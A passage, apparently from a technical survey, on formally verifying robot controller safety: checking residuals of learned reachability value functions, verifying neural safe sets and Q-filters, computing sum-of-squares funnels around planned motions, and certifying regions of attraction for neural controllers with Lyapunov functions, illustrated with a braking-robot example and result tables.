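The remaining 1% can invalidate the guarantee for many more states than it contains. For the braking robot at distances up to 10 m and speeds between 2 and 5 m/s, suppose that the learned value is correct within 5 m of the wall but exactly 1 m too high beyond 5.05 m. The error falls to zero across the 5 cm strip between, which contains 0.5% of the states. Everywhere else r is zero, so the 99% bound gives δ = 0 and no shift. But a robot that is 5.5 m from the wall at 4.2 m/s needs 5.9 m to stop, and its learned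 value is about +0.6 m. Every robot that approaches the wall from beyond the strip has to cross it.

Lin and Bansal avoid this problem because each of their samples is a complete run, which includes any bad strip it passes through. Their bound on the share of failing states is therefore valid. Turning a bound on r into a safe set requires checking r at every state.

### Checking the residual at every state

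*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) checks the residual with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. The solver, dReal, searches for a state and time at which the residual exceeds a tolerance ε₂. If it finds one, training continues with extra samples nearby. If it proves that none exists, the bound holds throughout the region. If the error at the final time T is also at most ε₁, the true value at time t lies within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the learned one. This gives inner and outer approximations of the safe set. Because the guarantee depends on the worst residual, the training loss also includes the largest residual in each batch.

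In *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) certified a value function learned by reinforcement learning for the double integrator. This system has a position, a speed and a commanded acceleration, like the braking robot without a disturbance. Their network has two hidden layers of 40 sine neurons. dReal found no state with position and speed both between −2.5 and 2.5 where the residual exceeded 0.1, up to a numerical precision of 10⁻⁸. At the discount rate they used, this also limits the error in the value to 0.1.

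This value adds up a cost that is negative inside a target set and zero elsewhere, rather than measuring a margin, so it is negative at exactly the states from which the robot can reach the target. Discounting preserves the sign because it makes later costs smaller but never zero. The robot can therefore certainly reach the target from any state with a learned value below −0.1.

The outer approximation contains every state with a learned value of at most 0.1. The true value is never positive, so with an error of at most 0.1, the approximation includes the whole box. The certificate is therefore informative when the target is a place to reach, but it can't show that the robot will avoid a failure set.

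The solver also checked the residual only inside the box, so the bound is justified only for motions that stay there. A robot at position 2.4 moving outwards at speed 2.4 leaves the box under every allowed command.

*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman* (2026) applies the same idea to a pendulum with two state variables and a network of 400 neurons. It uses the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN to find the smallest residual bound it can prove. The paper describes higher dimensions as still challenging.

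### Verifying the safe set directly

A learned function can mark out a safe set without being close to the true value. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, fix a controller and verify only two conditions:

- Every state that the network calls safe lies outside the failure set.
- From every such state, the controller's next step leads to another state that the network calls safe.

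By induction, a robot that starts in the set never fails. The set may be smaller than the largest possible one, in which case it leaves out some safe states, but the guarantee still holds.

A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, can check both conditions. As with hybrid zonotopes, each ReLU neuron gets one such variable. The solver searches for a state that the network classifies as safe but whose successor it classifies as unsafe. If no such state exists, the condition holds. The value network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and appears twice, once for each state. A network of the same size often represents the dynamics, which brings the total to 192 neurons. In the worst case, the number of combinations of 0s and 1s that the solver must check doubles with every neuron.

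The method, called Cersyve, therefore tries to leave little for the solver to do:

1. Train the value network on a discounted equation, with an extra penalty when nearby states activate different neurons. This gives the network fewer linear pieces for the solver to examine.
2. Search for counterexamples with gradients, a thousand at a time, and retrain on them. The search turns to follow the edge of the claimed set, where counterexamples tend to lie.
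3. When the search finds no more, run the exact solver. If it finds a counterexample, go back to step 2.

Retraining on counterexamples tends to shrink the claimed safe set, sometimes to nothing. To counter this, Yang and colleagues look for states just outside the set that satisfy the safety constraint and enter the set in one step. A valid safe set remains valid when such states are added, so the training raises the values of these states.

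Cersyve found verified value functions for all nine of its benchmark tasks, which have two to six state variables. For the double integrator, fine-tuning and verification took 29 seconds, and the verified set contained 94% of the states from which the controller stays safe. A robot arm with six state variables took 14 minutes and 15 calls to the solver, and its verified set contained only 40% of those states. The difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. The final proof took 5.5 seconds for the arm, which has linear dynamics, but 172 seconds for a cart-pole with four state variables and nonlinear dynamics.

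For one of the tasks, other researchers had used an unverified value function as a safety filter on a real robot dog. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this function classified as safe but from which the robot violated its safety constraint. The verified network correctly excluded that state.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) improves the search for counterexamples by using randomized decision trees to find whole boxes of states that violate the conditions, then drawing training examples from them. For the robot arm, the verified share was 70%, up from 49% with a newly tuned version of the older search. The average time fell from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds, though the older method's time varied widely between runs. On the cart-pole, the new search was faster but its verified set was no larger, because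 boxes fit that problem's curved boundaries poorly.

For nonlinear robots, both methods prove safety for a ReLU network fitted to the dynamics, not for the original equations. Clement and colleagues state this as an assumption and suggest adding a margin for the fitting error. The braking robot's value changes by up to 2 m per m/s at speeds up to 3 m/s, so if the fitted speed is off by 0.01 m/s, the next value would have to exceed 0.02 m instead of zero. The proofs also leave out disturbances and the time between steps.

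Clement and colleagues verified the safe set of a racing-car controller using a model that assumed the free corridor had a constant width. In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles and disturbances, the controller collided four times when it drove alone. The corridor's changing width may be part of the reason.

### Verifying the value of a command

A robot that uses a value function V as a filter has to predict its next state, which requires an onboard dynamics model. In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead learn a function Q(x, u) that directly rates the safety of a command u in a state x. The filter allows any command that Q rates as safe.

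The conditions are similar to Cersyve's. If Q rates command u as safe in state x, then x must lie outside the failure set, and the next state must have at least one command that Q also rates as safe. Searching all commands for every possible next state would be hard, so Li and colleagues train a second network to suggest one. If Q rates the suggested command as safe, the second condition holds. If it doesn't, another command may still satisfy the condition, so the check can reject a Q that meets both conditions but can't accept one that doesn't. The proof needs a dynamics model to determine the next state, even though the filter doesn't.

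Over a short time step, a command changes the value by roughly the command times a slope that depends on the state. An ordinary ReLU network represents such products poorly, so Li and colleagues multiply the outputs of two small networks, one that takes the state and one that takes both the state and the command. On four tasks with three to six inputs, counting both state and command, the verified safe sets had sizes between 0.47 and 0.69. An ordinary network with more than twice as many parameters ended with an empty set on all four.

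### The size of systems with a sound proof

The table compares these results with the largest network Givens and colleagues trained. Times include fine-tuning, and a dash means no time was reported.

| Work | Result | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solanki and colleagues, double integrator | Residual bound in a box | 2 | 80 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, robot dog | Verified safe set | 5 | 64 | 646 s |
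| Yang and colleagues, robot arm | Verified safe set | 6 | 64 | 859 s |
| Clement and colleagues, robot arm | Verified safe set | 6 | 64 | 1,732 s |
| Givens and colleagues, quadrotor | Sampled estimate only | 13 | 1,536 | – |

The quadrotor network has roughly 530,000 weights, about 400 times as many as a verified network for the robot arm. Other learned value functions take 80 state variables or a camera-style image as input, which puts them even further beyond what a verifier can handle. Clement and colleagues verified networks with twice as many neurons, but only for a pendulum with two state variables.

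For a larger robot, the controller may be easier to verify than the value function. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* includes the option of putting the learned safety controller into the closed loop and propagating sets forward, as the competition tools did for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The proof then covers only one starting set and one horizon, but it does not depend on the learned value function being correct.

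## Computing a funnel around a planned motion

The sound proofs for learned value functions handled at most six state variables, partly because each had to cover a whole region of states. A funnel covers far fewer states, only those close to one planned motion.

The controller that keeps the robot on the plan is usually linear. The learned component can then be a planner that chooses among motions with proven funnels, as in the drone libraries described later.

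### The braking robot's funnel

Suppose the plan is to brake at a constant rate, with planned speed v₀(t) and planned command u₀. The tracking controller adds a correction that is proportional to the speed error e = v − v₀:

u = u₀ − 2e

Since v₀ changes at the rate u₀, the error obeys

e' = −2e + d,  |d| ≤ 0.5

Suppose that the error is at most 0.5 m/s at the start, and let r(t) be the largest error possible at time t. When e = r, the worst disturbance gives e' = −2r + 0.5, and the same holds with opposite signs when e = −r. The largest error therefore follows r' = −2r + 0.5, which gives

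r(t) = 0.25 + 0.25 exp(−2t)

The tube shrinks from 0.5 m/s towards 0.25 m/s. It can't get narrower than that, because at 0.25 m/s a constant disturbance cancels the correction.

The position error grows at most at rate r(t), so it can grow by 0.36 m in the first second. After that it can grow by about 0.25 m every second, because this controller corrects only the speed. Braking from 3 m/s at 1 m/s² takes 3 seconds and 4.5 m, and by then the position error can be 0.87 m. The plan is therefore safe if the robot starts farther from the wall than 5.4 m plus any initial position error. The best possible controller needs only 3 m. When the plan ends, the robot may still be moving at 0.25 m/s, so another controller has to take over.

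The plan can't use the robot's full braking capacity. The control limit is 2 m/s² and the correction can be as large as 2 × 0.5 = 1 m/s², so planned braking must stay at or below 1 m/s². If the plan used the full 2 m/s², a robot going too fast couldn't brake any harder to get back to the plan.

For a robot with more state variables, let x̄ be the deviation from the plan. A function V(x̄, t) measures the size of the deviation, and the funnel contains every state where V is at most a level ρ(t). The robot cannot leave if

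V' ≤ ρ' wherever V = ρ

On the boundary of the funnel, V may not grow faster than its level ρ, though it may grow at any rate inside. For the braking robot, V = e² and ρ = r². On the boundary, the worst disturbance gives V' = 2r(−2r + 0.5), which equals ρ', so the condition holds with equality.

### The procedure

Jaffar (2026), in *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*, describes the whole procedure and implements it in an open-source package called computeSOSFunnels:

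1. Plan the motion. An optimiser finds a sequence of states and commands that follows the dynamics and respects the control limits.
2. Design the tracking controller. A time-varying *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) uses a linear model of the robot around the plan and minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared corrections. A calculation backwards from the end of the plan gives the feedback gains K(t) and a matrix S(t), where x̄ᵀS(t)x̄ is the cost still to come from a deviation x̄.
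3. Write down how the deviation changes under this controller, and replace the formula with a third-order Taylor polynomial.
4. Take V = x̄ᵀS(t)x̄ as the first candidate and guess a level ρ(t). This makes each slice of the funnel an ellipsoid. Near the plan, V tends to fall as the robot moves, because the controller is paying off the remaining cost.
5. Prove the boundary condition at a series of sample times.
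6. Adjust V and ρ to improve the funnel, prove the condition again, and repeat until the improvement is small.

For the braking robot, step 2 gives the gain of 2 if the squared speed error has four times the weight of the squared correction. Steps 5 and 6 need a way to prove that a polynomial is never negative.

### Sums of squares

Deciding whether a polynomial is never negative is NP-hard from degree four upwards, so no known method is fast in every case. A *sum of squares* is easier to find, and it can't be negative. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, give this example:

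2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)²

To find such squares, write the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z lists the products x², y² and xy, and Q is a symmetric matrix known as the *Gram matrix*. Matching the coefficients leaves one number a free, because x² times y² is the same as xy times xy:

| Q | x² | y² | xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | a | 1 |
| y² | a | 5 | 0 |
| xy | 1 | 0 | −1 − 2a |

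The polynomial is a sum of squares if some choice of a makes Q *positive semidefinite*, which means that zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every vector z. With a = 1, the last diagonal entry is −3, so Q is not positive semidefinite. Every a between −3 and about −0.77 works, and a = −3 gives the two squares above. Finding a suitable Q is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers handle well.

Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. Jaffar cites the Motzkin polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. The method is therefore conservative, since the search can fail even when the condition is true.

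### Proving a condition only on the boundary

The funnel condition has to hold only where V = ρ, but a sum of squares is non-negative everywhere. The *S-procedure* closes this gap with an extra polynomial λ, the multiplier. It requires that

ρ' − V' − λ(ρ − V) is a sum of squares

The last term is zero on the boundary, so ρ' − V' cannot be negative there. Elsewhere, it can offset a negative ρ' − V'.

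For example, suppose that a deviation x obeys x' = −x + x³. The first term pulls it back to the plan and the second pushes it away, and beyond x = 1 the push is stronger. Take V = x² and a constant level ρ. Then −V' = 2x² − 2x⁴, which is negative for large x and so is not a sum of squares. With the multiplier λ = 2x², the expression becomes

2x² − 2x⁴ − 2x²(ρ − x²) = 2(1 − ρ)x²

This is a square for every ρ up to 1, so the proof covers the whole range in which the robot recovers.

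In general, neither the multiplier nor the funnel is known in advance. A semidefinite program can't search for both at once, because λ multiplies V and ρ. The usual method is to fix the funnel and find multipliers, then fix the multipliers and improve the funnel, and repeat. In the example, suppose we start from ρ = 0.5 and try multipliers of the form bx². The expression becomes (2 − bρ)x² + (b − 2)x⁴, so any b from 2 to 4 works. If the solver returns the middle value, 3, the next step can raise ρ to 0.67. Two more rounds give 0.80 and 0.89, and ρ keeps rising towards 1 in smaller and smaller steps.

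In this example a larger funnel is better because it contains more states from which the robot recovers. A safety claim needs the narrowest funnel that still contains the starting set, so computeSOSFunnels lowers the levels instead. It uses another multiplier to prove that the starting set lies inside the first slice.

### From LQR-trees to a real robot

Roboticists had long described feedback controllers as funnels that guide many starting states into a few final ones, but they had no general way to compute which starting states a funnel covered. *LQR-Trees* (Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues, 2009) computes them using sums of squares. The algorithm builds a tree of funnels backwards from a goal. It picks a random state and skips it if a funnel already contains it. Otherwise it plans a motion from that state to the tree and computes a funnel around that motion.

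For a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, 13 branches were enough for the funnels to contain all of the next 1,000 random states. A standard random search tree for the same pendulum had 5,600 nodes, though each node took much less computation than a branch with its proof.

That algorithm set the level one time interval at a time. Tobenkin, Manchester and Tedrake (2010), in *Invariant Funnels around Trajectories using Sum-of-Squares Programming*, replaced this with the alternation and compared two ways of treating time. The exact method includes time as another variable in the polynomials, so the proof covers every moment. The faster method checks the condition only at sample times. For a satellite with six state variables, one round took about 6,650 seconds with the exact method and 330 seconds with sampling. The funnels were almost identical.

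*Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming* (Majumdar, Ahmadi and Tedrake, 2012) reports the first hardware tests of such funnels. The robot was an Acrobot, a double pendulum that has to swing itself up and balance using only a motor at its elbow. Its drive slips above 5 newton-metres, so the proof had to include the torque limit. The alternation also searched for a better tracking controller, which made the verified set of starting states larger than with LQR. The alternation took 39 rounds of about two minutes each.

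The robot swung up and balanced in all 30 trials from random states inside the funnel, but the measured states left the funnel towards the end of the motion. This never happened in 100 simulations, so Majumdar and colleagues blamed errors in the model and in the state estimates, including the slipping drive. V is also very steep near the end, so a small deviation can put the robot outside the funnel. The proof doesn't guarantee success from there. The robot presumably still succeeded because the balancing controller, which took over at the end, could recover from more states than the proof covered.

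### How the work grows with the number of state variables

The size of the Gram matrix largely determines the amount of computation. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, z lists every product of the variables up to degree d, including the constant 1. The number of such products is

C(n + d, d) = (n + d)! / (n! d!)

In the funnel condition, V is quadratic and the dynamics are cubic, so V' has degree 4. The degree of λV is 2 more than that of the multiplier λ, so a multiplier of degree 2 gives d = 2 and one of degree 4 gives d = 3. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the Gram matrix has C(14, 2) = 91 rows when d = 2 and C(15, 3) = 455 when d = 3. The matrix is symmetric, so it has 4,186 unknown entries when d = 2 and 103,740 when d = 3. Each sample time needs its own matrix.

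The table gives Jaffar's timings for one full alternation on a six-core laptop processor, with 40 sample times for the unicycle (a simple wheeled robot) and 25 for the other two systems.

| System (state variables) | Multiplier degree | Rows in Gram matrix | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle (3) | 2 | 10 | 7.8 s |
| Unicycle (3) | 6 | 35 | 31 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | 2 | 15 | 7.1 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | 6 | 70 | 66 s |
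| Quadrotor (12) | 2 | 91 | 4.6 min |
| Quadrotor (12) | 4 | 455 | did not finish |

Raising the degree from 2 to 6 improved the funnel only slightly, shrinking its volume by 3.8% for the unicycle and 9.4% for the cart-pole.

Setting up the semidefinite programs took most of the computation time. The solver took at most 6.4% for the two small systems and 9 to 20% for the quadrotor. The programs have the same structure in every round, so Jaffar suggests building them once and changing only the numbers. That would help less for larger robots, since the solver's time per sample grew 650-fold from the unicycle to the quadrotor.

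For a fixed degree d, the number of unknown entries grows polynomially with n, whereas a grid of states grows exponentially. With d = 2, the growth is roughly n⁴. The 24 joint variables of a legged robot would still need a matrix with 325 rows at d = 2, or about 53,000 unknown entries per sample time, and 4.3 million entries at d = 3.

Disturbances also add to n, because the condition must hold for every disturbance within the bound. Adding three wind components to the quadrotor would raise n from 12 to 15 and more than double the number of entries. Majumdar and colleagues describe how to include disturbances by adding multipliers, but computeSOSFunnels computes funnels without disturbances.

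### Which initial guesses fail

The alternation must start from a funnel that satisfies the condition. Once the first multiplier step succeeds, every later step starts from a funnel proven to satisfy it, so in exact arithmetic only the first step can fail.

Jaffar tried 16 initial guesses for the unicycle. All used V from the LQR controller, with a level that fell exponentially from the start of the plan to the end. Seven guesses were too small at the start to contain the required starting set or too large at the end to fit in the required final set. Comparing ellipsoids shows this before any solver runs. Four others, all with starting levels of 0.36 or higher, failed in the first multiplier step. The five that succeeded had starting levels of 0.26 or lower. A wide funnel extends into states where the nonlinear terms are strong, as in the one-variable example, where any level above 1 fails.

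The choice among the five successful guesses changed the final volume by only 4.6%. The alternation can also stop early, since four rounds reduced the objective 90% as much as 20 rounds did. The objective is the sum of the levels, a proxy for the volume, and after the fourth round, reducing it no longer steadily reduced the volume.

### Gaps in the certificate and how to close them

A funnel straight from such a program is not yet a sound proof for the robot's equations of motion.

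The first difficulty is that the Taylor polynomial is least accurate far from the plan, and the boundary is the part of the funnel farthest from it. Jaffar checked 39,000 boundary states on each of three unicycle funnels against the true dynamics and found no violations. This is good evidence but not a proof, and the tightest case passed by only 0.6%.

A proof needs a bound on the Taylor error, which can then be treated as a disturbance of that size. Suppose a robot drives at 0.75 m/s and drifts sideways at 0.75 sin θ, where θ is its heading error. The third-order polynomial θ − θ³/6 differs from sin θ by at most |θ|⁵/120, so if the funnel keeps θ within 0.5 radians of zero, the error in the sideways speed is at most 0.0002 m/s. Alternatively, sin θ and cos θ can be treated as two variables whose squares add up to 1, which is exact but increases n.

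Checking a funnel only at sample times does not prove that it holds between them. Suppose we check the braking robot's funnel only at the start of a quarter-second interval, when e² can be 0.25 and must be falling by at least 0.5 per second. A level that falls at this rate for the whole interval passes the check and ends at 0.125, which corresponds to an error of 0.35 m/s. But the true error can still be 0.40 m/s at that point, because the correction weakens as the error shrinks.

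Fejlek and Ratschan (2022) found this problem in practice in *Computing Funnels Using Numerical Optimization Based Falsifiers*. For a pendulum, sum-of-squares funnels had a volume of 63.5 with samples every 0.1 s, compared with 30.3 with samples every 0.01 s. Simulations showed that the computed funnels were wrong, even for the polynomial model. Tobenkin and colleagues proved that fine enough sampling exposes any given violation, but they had no formula for how fine it must be. Their exact method avoids this problem, though it took about 20 times as long for the satellite.

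The funnel computation in computeSOSFunnels also omits control limits. The planned commands respect them, but the feedback can push the total command over the limit inside the funnel. One repair is to require that the command stay within the limits everywhere in the funnel, as in the braking example. *Robust Data-Driven Control for Nonlinear Systems Using their Digital Twins* (2025) does this by keeping the whole ellipsoid of possible corrections within the input limits. The number of extra conditions grows only in proportion to the number of motors, but the funnel may be smaller than necessary.

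The other repair proves the boundary condition separately for commands at the upper limit, at the lower limit and in between. With it, the braking robot could plan for 1.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². If the robot is 0.5 m/s too fast, the controller commands 2.5 m/s² of braking, but the robot can only brake at 2 m/s². The 0.5 m/s² beyond the planned braking is just enough to cancel the worst disturbance, so the error doesn't grow. The tube then stays 0.5 m/s wide instead of shrinking. Each motor can be in any of the three cases, so the proof has to cover 3^m combinations for m motors, which is 81 for a quadrotor and 531,441 for a legged robot with twelve joints.

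Finally, solvers work with rounded numbers, so the polynomial zᵀQz matches the intended one only approximately. Roux (2022), in a talk on the same method, showed a solver returning an incorrect invariant for a two-line program without any warning. Martin-Dorel and Roux account for the mismatch by computing δ, the largest difference between the two polynomials' coefficients, which is typically about 10⁻⁸. If Q has s rows and is still positive semidefinite after sδ is subtracted from every diagonal entry, the intended polynomial has an exact sum-of-squares form. Their software runs this check in the proof assistant Coq and accounts for the check's own rounding errors.

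The check needs some slack. In the earlier example, a = −3 lies at the edge of the allowed range, so even a tiny subtraction makes Q fail. With a = −2, one could subtract about 0.65 from each diagonal entry. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) describes how to create slack by requiring from the start that Q exceed a small positive margin. *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (2020) explains another approach, which is to round the solver's numbers to fractions and correct them until the identity is exact. Martin-Dorel and Roux warn that these fractions can become very long.

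### Cheaper relaxations and falsifiers

One way to reduce the computation is to allow only Gram matrices that are *diagonally dominant*, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with this property is always positive semidefinite, and a linear program can find one. A less strict version, which allows rescaling, needs a second-order cone program, which is easier to solve than a semidefinite program. Both versions are more conservative than the semidefinite program. In the earlier example, diagonal dominance requires a to be between −1 and 1 in the first row and at most −1 in the last row, so the range for a shrinks from between −3 and −0.77 to the single value −1.

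*Robust Entry Vehicle Guidance with Sampling-Based Invariant Funnels* (Derollez, Le Cleac'h and Manchester, 2020) keeps the full Gram matrix but avoids the multipliers. It requires the sum-of-squares identity to hold only at a finite number of points on the funnel's boundary. With enough well-chosen points, this is equivalent to requiring it on the whole boundary, because a polynomial of limited degree is determined there by its values at those points. The method took about a minute on a laptop to compute a funnel for a spacecraft entering the Martian atmosphere, with six state variables and bounded errors in wind and air density. The funnel still relies on a Taylor polynomial and on discrete time steps.

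Other methods use no polynomials. *Joint Observer-Based Output-Feedback Robust Guidance and Control Funnel Synthesis* (2026) bounds the nonlinear terms by how fast they can change, and includes the error in the estimated state. It estimates those bounds from samples on the funnel's boundary, so they may be too low.

Fejlek and Ratschan postpone the proof and first size the funnel by searching for counterexamples. Their method works backwards from the end of the plan. At each time, it uses a numerical optimiser to look for a state inside the funnel from which the robot would leave it. If it finds one, it shrinks the funnel and searches again. It accepts the funnel's size at that time when many searches in a row, each from a random starting point, find nothing. Reist builds LQR-trees in a similar way, by simulating the robot from random states inside a hypothetical funnel.

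For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the falsifier took 44 to 76 seconds on the polynomial model, and the sum-of-squares method took 538 to 1,784 seconds. The two methods produced similar funnels in most cases. The falsifier also worked for a chain of 20 pendulums, which has 40 state variables, and took 67 minutes. With 11 pendulums, a single round of the sum-of-squares method took almost three and a half hours, even on a linear model.

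A falsifier's funnel is only a candidate, because the optimiser may have missed a state that escapes. But it makes a good initial guess for the sum-of-squares alternation. Fejlek and Ratschan shrank the quadrotor's candidate slightly and started the alternation from it. The solver then needed 2 or 3 rounds instead of 7 to 12, and its time fell to between 158 and 313 seconds.

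## Stability regions for neural controllers

Sum-of-squares funnels need polynomial dynamics, and a neural controller makes the closed loop far from polynomial. A Taylor polynomial of a ReLU network matches only the linear piece around the plan, not the kinks beyond it. Polynomial conditions can describe each ReLU exactly, but each neuron then adds a variable. For a robot with two state variables and a 64-neuron controller, the problem has 66 variables, and the smaller Gram matrix (d = 2) grows from 6 rows to 2,278.

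Researchers therefore train two networks together, a controller and a certificate, and then prove the certificate with bound propagation. The certificate is usually a *Lyapunov function* V, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It measures how far the robot is from its resting point, so small values are good, as in the funnels. It has to meet three conditions:

- V is zero at the resting point.
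- V is positive everywhere else.
- V falls as the robot moves, so ∇V · f(x, π(x)) < 0. If the controller acts in steps, V must be lower after each step.

### From a verified box to a region of attraction

Suppose the braking robot should come to rest one metre from the wall. Let q = p − 1 be its distance from that point, and let the controller command u = q − v. A network would normally take the place of this formula. Without a disturbance, q' = −v and v' = q − v, and the function

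V = 1.5q² − qv + v²

changes at the rate V' = −q² − v². It falls everywhere except at the resting point. A verifier could confirm this on the box where q and v both lie between −1 and 1. The command stays within the 2 m/s² limit there, and the edge q = −1 is the wall.

A robot that is 10 cm from the wall and approaching at 1 m/s is inside this box, and its V is falling. It still hits the wall, because it needs at least 25 cm to stop. The decrease condition doesn't keep the robot in the box, and the proof doesn't apply outside it.

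A level set of V solves this problem. The lowest value of V on the edge of the box is 0.83. A robot that starts inside the box with V below 0.83 can't reach the edge, because V would have to rise first. So it stays in the box, V keeps falling towards zero, and the robot settles. These starting states fill 59% of the box. The robot that crashes doesn't start in one of them, since its V starts at 3.1. Because the wall is an edge of the box, the same argument proves that a robot starting in any of these states never hits it.

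The level of 0.83 is lower than necessary. On the edges v = 1 and v = −1, the controller is already reducing the speed, so the robot can't leave the box there. It can leave only through the wall edge while approaching or through the far edge while backing away, and V is at least 1.5 at those points. If the verifier also checks the direction of motion at the edges, the level can rise to 1.5. The part of the region inside the box then covers 87% of the box.

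When a controller acts in discrete steps, the state could jump past the edge of the box. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) surround the box with a ring wide enough to contain every state outside the box that the system could reach from inside it in one step. They set the level just below the lowest value of V in the ring.

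### The training loop

Ledesma Martin and Pauli's procedure, which builds on earlier work, is typical:

1. Train the controller to imitate a conventional linear one (LQR). Joint training from random weights often fails.
2. Train the certificate until V mostly falls under that controller.
3. Train both together. Every ten rounds, start from random states and follow the gradient towards the largest rise in V. Add the violations to the training data, with the penalty max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ), where x⁺ is the next state and δ a small margin.
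4. Divide the box into cells and compute an upper bound on the change in V in each. If every bound is negative, the proof is complete. Otherwise, return to step 3 with the counterexamples.
5. Choose the level set.

In step 4, alpha-beta-CROWN bounds the robot's nonlinear dynamics above and below with linear functions, and a mixed-integer solver handles the networks exactly. The check excludes a small neighbourhood of the resting point, where the decrease in V approaches zero. The proof therefore shows that the robot gets close to the resting point, but not that it settles exactly there.

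Other verifiers use *branch and bound*. They bound V and its rate of change over a box of states, and accept the box if the bounds prove either that V decreases throughout the box or that it lies above the chosen level throughout. Otherwise they split the box and check each part.

### Larger regions

In 2024, Lujie Yang and colleagues published Lyapunov-stable neural control. The method searches for counterexamples during training with gradient steps, which take little compute, and uses alpha-beta-CROWN for the proof afterwards. It also allows the region to touch the edge of the box, as in the example with level 1.5. Later that year, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues introduced certified training with branch and bound. It computes guaranteed bounds over whole boxes of states during training and splits the boxes whose bounds are too loose, which makes the trained networks easier to verify.

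Both methods require the user to choose the box in advance, and a poor choice limits the region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, instead start with a small box and let it grow. They rely on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov that describes the region of attraction exactly. One version adds up the robot's squared distance from the resting point over all future time:

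I(x) = ∫₀^∞ |x(t)|² dt,  W(x) = tanh(a · I(x))

Here a is a positive constant, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. W is below 1 if the robot settles quickly enough for I to be finite, and equals 1 if the robot never settles, because I is then infinite. For the earlier one-variable system x' = −x + x³, with a = 1, the formula gives W = x²/(2 − x²). W reaches 1 at x = ±1, where the system stops recovering.

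Simulating every run until it settles would take too long, so the method simulates a short stretch, often only 50 steps of a millisecond each, and uses the network's current estimate of W for the rest. It trains on states inside the estimated region and on states where W is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely find states inside the region, since the final region for a cart-pole fills less than 1% of its box. Every so often, the method simulates runs from the estimated region and enlarges the box to contain the ones that settle.

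A second stage then trains on counterexamples. Both stages were needed. After the first stage, all simulated cart-pole runs settled, but the certificate still had violations. Counterexample training alone produced nothing that passed even a simulation test.

Li and colleagues also design the controller so that its command at the resting point is exactly the one that holds the robot still. They found that released networks from an earlier method lacked this property. One, for a system like the braking robot, commanded an acceleration of 0.37 at the supposed resting point, so the robot would not have stayed there and the certificate was void.

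The table compares average region volumes, measured in the units of the state variables, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. The quadrotor here moves only in a vertical plane. The sizes for the first three methods come from Li and colleagues, who timed only their own proofs.

| System (state variables) | Lyapunov-stable control | Certified training | Zubov two-stage | Structured functions | Proof time, Zubov |
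|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor (2) | 71 | 488 | 2,947 | 821 | 3.6 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering (2) | 24 | 15 | 122 | 24 | 3.8 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | – | 0.93 | 306 | – | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 2.3 | 45 | 6.6 million | – | no full proof |

The regions grow much less in width than in volume. In six dimensions, a region with 150,000 times the volume is about seven times as wide in each direction. The only check on the quadrotor's region was also just a search for counterexamples, which found none. Li and colleagues spent 58 hours proving that the quadrotor can't leave a smaller level set, but this doesn't show that it settles.

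The proofs are difficult partly because the continuous-time condition multiplies the slopes of V by the dynamics, and linear bounds on products are loose. When the verifier finds a counterexample near the edge of the level set, it saves some time by shrinking the set to exclude that state, and all boxes it has already verified remain valid. For the two-variable systems, the verifier took 3 to 4 seconds, while the older solver dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours.

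For a full quadrotor with 12 state variables, longer searches still found states where V does not decrease. More than a million simulated runs all settled, but this gives only a statistical guarantee that the failure rate is at most about three in a million, at 95% confidence.

The structured functions in the table are the November 2026 work of Ledesma Martin and Pauli. Their best design guarantees the first two Lyapunov conditions for any weights, so the verifier has to prove only the decrease:

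V(x) = ½ |G(x) − G(0)|²

The network G multiplies the distance between any two states by a factor between μ and ν, where μ is positive, so V is at least ½μ²|x|². These bounds also limit the longest radius of a level set to at most ν/μ times the shortest. Rounder level sets can fill more of a square box before they touch its edge. In single training runs for the pendulum, the region had an area of 1,511 with ν/μ = 2 and 232 with ν/μ = 32.

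After training, the verifier checks one ring after another around the original box until a check fails. This increased the average size of the pendulum's region from 132 to 821 without retraining. The whole procedure took about four minutes for the pendulum and under three for path tracking. A simpler V can work better. On path tracking, a quadratic function reached 56 after the expansion, compared with 24 for the best network design.

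### Disturbances and finished policies

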